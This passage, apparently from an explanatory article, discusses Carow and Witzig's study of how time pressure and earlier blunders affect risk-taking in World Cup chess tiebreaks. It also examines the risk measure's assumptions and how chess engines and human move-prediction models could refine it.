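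This works only if nothing else makes risk change differently in slow and fast games. Tiredness might, because a classical game can last for hours. Carow and Witzig state this assumption but can't test it directly. They did check whether players who took less risk on average in the classical games were more likely to end up in tiebreaks, and found no link.

The method concerns the time left on the clock, not the time spent on a move, so it doesn't conflict with the LMU press release *Complex decisions*, which links quick decisions to good ones.

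### A small effect that depends on classical games

With the expected time in the model, the sign reverses. Each minute less on the clock lowers the variance by 0.12%, and an hour less lowers it by about 7%. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over a quarter of the gap between the most solid and the most aggressive openings. The table shows the estimates for 10 minutes less in different parts of the data:

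| Moves included | Change in variance | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.2% | Yes |
| At least 30 seconds left | −1.1% | Yes |
| Without the first 10 moves by each player | −1.7% | Yes |
| Players rated 2700 or higher | −1.9% | Yes |
| Decisive games | −1.5% | Yes |
| Drawn games | −0.3% | No |
| Games the player must win | −3.0% | Yes |
| Tiebreak games only | −2.0% | No |

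The effect hardly changes when moves made in the last few seconds are left out, so it doesn't come only from last-second panic. It also remains when Carow and Witzig use between three and seven replies instead of five. The effect is about twice as large when they measure risk by the variance of the engine's evaluations instead of the variance of the difficulties.

The last row, which excludes the classical games, is more of a problem because its margin of error is so wide that less time could either raise or lower risk. Classical games supply about 60% of the moves and most of the variation in time, so removing them was bound to reduce precision. But the evidence therefore depends on comparing classical games with faster ones, the comparison tiredness would distort most.

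The size of the effect also depends on how the model treats time. In the main version, a minute has the same effect whether a player has an hour left or two minutes. In another version, which uses the logarithm of the time left, halving the time lowers the variance by about 9%. A drop from 57 minutes to 17, the averages for classical and rapid games, would lower the variance by about 5% in the main version and 15% in the logarithmic one.

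#### When a player has to win

A player who loses the first of two games has to win the second to stay in the tournament. In these must-win games, the estimated effect of time pressure is two and a half times as large as in the whole sample. Carow and Witzig conclude that the effect is particularly strong when the tournament is at stake. But the two estimates differ by less than two standard errors, so the gap could be due to chance.

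The baseline for each game removes any overall difference in risk, so the result also doesn't show that players who must win are more cautious than usual. They could take many more risks than usual and still become more careful as the clock runs down.

### Why rapid games don't look safer

Average risk is no lower in rapid games than in classical games, although one might expect it to be if less time makes players cautious. The table gives the average logarithm of the variance for each time control, followed by three differences from classical games on the same scale, where −0.05 means about 5% less variance. The adjusted difference is a rough calculation that uses Carow and Witzig's coefficients to account for the positions the players faced.

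| Time control | Average minutes left | Average risk (log) | Raw difference | Adjusted difference | Difference predicted from the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 57 | 2.23 | – | – | – |
| Rapid | 17 | 2.33 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 2.34 | +0.11 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 2.25 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

Positions in the faster games were somewhat harder on average, and the alternatives to the move played were riskier. These differences explain most of the higher raw risk in rapid games. Even after adjusting for them, only the 5-minute games come close to the prediction.

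The remaining gap doesn't contradict the main result, because the baselines remove differences in the level of risk between games. Matches that reach a tiebreak may differ from others in ways that affect risk, such as their players and openings. But the gap does mean that the evidence for caution comes entirely from how risk changes during a game.

The adjustment also doesn't account for how players reached each position. If players in rapid games steer towards sharp positions early on and then choose the safer moves available there, the model will count them as cautious. The result therefore applies to choices within a position and doesn't show that people play safer games overall when they have less time.

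In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) used a different measure and found a different pattern across whole games. They drew a network for each position, with links between pieces that attack or defend each other and between pieces and the empty squares they control. Tension was higher when the network was more densely connected. At every rating level they examined on Lichess, rapid games had slightly more total tension than blitz games, and top players' classical games had more than their faster games.

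This fits the idea that people allow more complicated positions when they have time to handle them. But Cerioli and colleagues compared different games, often played by different people. They also added up the tension over the first 150 half-moves, so games that end early tend to have lower totals. And even when a position has many mutual threats, the difficulty of the next move may not depend on the opponent's reply.

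### Riskier moves after mistakes

Carow and Witzig also found that the variance of a player's move was about 10% higher than otherwise expected if the player's previous move had lost at least 50 centipawns, and 11% higher if it had lost at least 100. They note that *Risk-taking in adversarial games* also found riskier play after blunders in online games, using a measure based on engine evaluations.

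The comparison uses moves by the same player in the same game, so the result doesn't simply reflect reckless players making more mistakes. But no outside event like the tiebreaks determines who blunders. A player may blunder because the position is confusing, and the next position will probably be confusing too. The controls for difficulty and for the risk of other moves account for this only to the extent that the network can detect it.

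The evidence on worse positions is weaker. Among positions where neither side was more than four pawns ahead, being a pawn behind was associated with about 2% more variance. Carow and Witzig found no clear link when they included all positions, or only those within two or three pawns of equality. Since being a pawn behind makes so little difference, the worse position can't explain most of the 10% increase after a mistake.

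They call the two patterns together "strategic loss aversion". In Kahneman and Tversky's theory, loss aversion means that a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. The theory separately predicts that people take more risks after a loss. The World Cup data bear on that prediction, though a player who is behind can have good reason to gamble.

### Caution, effort or missed moves?

Carow and Witzig describe the players as behaving as if they disliked risk under time pressure, but do not settle why. Players may want to save effort when they have little time to think. Or players with plenty of time may be more willing to make a risky move because they will still have time to deal with a hard position. This would be a sensible way to use the clock, consistent with what Russek and colleagues found.

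Both explanations suggest that players who are short of time should avoid moves that could lead to a very hard decision. Carow and Witzig's appendix can be used to test this because it has separate results for the hardest and the easiest of the five possible next moves. For every 10 minutes less that players had, the easiest one became about 0.5% harder, while the hardest one didn't measurably change. The variance fell because players had less chance of an easy next move.

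Someone trying to save effort would be unlikely to choose that. A player might still value predictability, for example to prepare the next move during the opponent's turn. The main estimate also stayed about the same when Carow and Witzig controlled for the average difficulty of the next five moves, so a general shift towards simpler positions doesn't explain the result.

The players may also have overlooked the risky moves. Sharp moves such as f4 often need calculation, and a player who lacks the time to find them will play something quieter without preferring it. World Cup players played worse in faster games. They found the engine's best move in 51% of positions in classical games and 45% in 5-minute games, and their average loss rose from 14.5 to 24.3 centipawns.

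Carow and Witzig's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When they added the quality of the chosen move to the model, the effect of time barely changed. Worse moves were also slightly riskier on average, unlike in the game between Brkic and Barrientos. But time pressure lowers the quality of moves, so controlling for quality can distort the estimate. The control also treats a missed sharp move and a missed quiet move alike.

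A more direct test would use positions where a sharp move and a quiet move are almost equally good, and where players with plenty of time choose each about equally often. Players short of time would seem to prefer safety if they switched to the quiet move even when the sharp one was easy to find, but if they switched only when the sharp move took long calculation, they would probably be missing it.

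A human move model that uses clock information could help find such positions. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, this information improved predictions by 0.6 percentage points for players rated 1200 to 1500 and by 0.9 points for those rated 2100 to 2500. The researchers suggest that stronger players respond to the clock more systematically, but they didn't test whether these players switch to safer moves. They also trained the model mainly on games by Lichess players rated 1200 to 2500, most of whom are far weaker than World Cup players.

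### Engine replies and human replies

The risk measure assumes that the player expects each of the engine's five best replies with equal probability. Considering only these five is reasonable at this level, since more than 90% of the moves in classical games were among the engine's top five. Equal probabilities are harder to defend, because players in those games chose the engine's first move about half the time and its fifth about 4% of the time.

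Suppose that four replies lead to a next move of difficulty 10 and one leads to a next move of difficulty 60. The measured variance is 400 regardless of which reply leads to the hard move. If we weight the replies by how often World Cup players play the engine's first to fifth choices, the variance is about 620 when the best reply leads to the hard move, and only 100 when the fifth-best does.

Carow and Witzig tried two other sets of weights, and the effect of time pressure was at least as large with both. One set makes each reply 0.8 times as likely as the one ranked above it, which still gives the fifth-best reply a weight of 12%, about three times its real frequency. Fixed weights also ignore the position, which can make a reply obvious or almost impossible to find.

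A model that predicts human moves could estimate these probabilities for each position, but it would have to give the full set, because the most likely reply alone has no variance. Kumar S found that even for players rated below 1100, whose moves are the hardest to predict, the move played was among the five that Otter rated most likely 86% of the time.

Existing models are poorly suited to World Cup games, though. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 only on online blitz, with time scrambles excluded, so researchers would need to retrain such a model on tournament games or at least check its probabilities against them. A suitable model would also let researchers look more than one move ahead, which Carow and Witzig wanted to do but considered too ambitious without realistic predictions of human play.

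A move's risk also depends on the opponent's clock. In a 5-minute tiebreak, both players are short of time, so the opponent is more likely to miss the best reply than in a classical game. This can make the same move riskier or safer, depending on which replies become more common, but Carow and Witzig's measure gives it the same risk at every time control.
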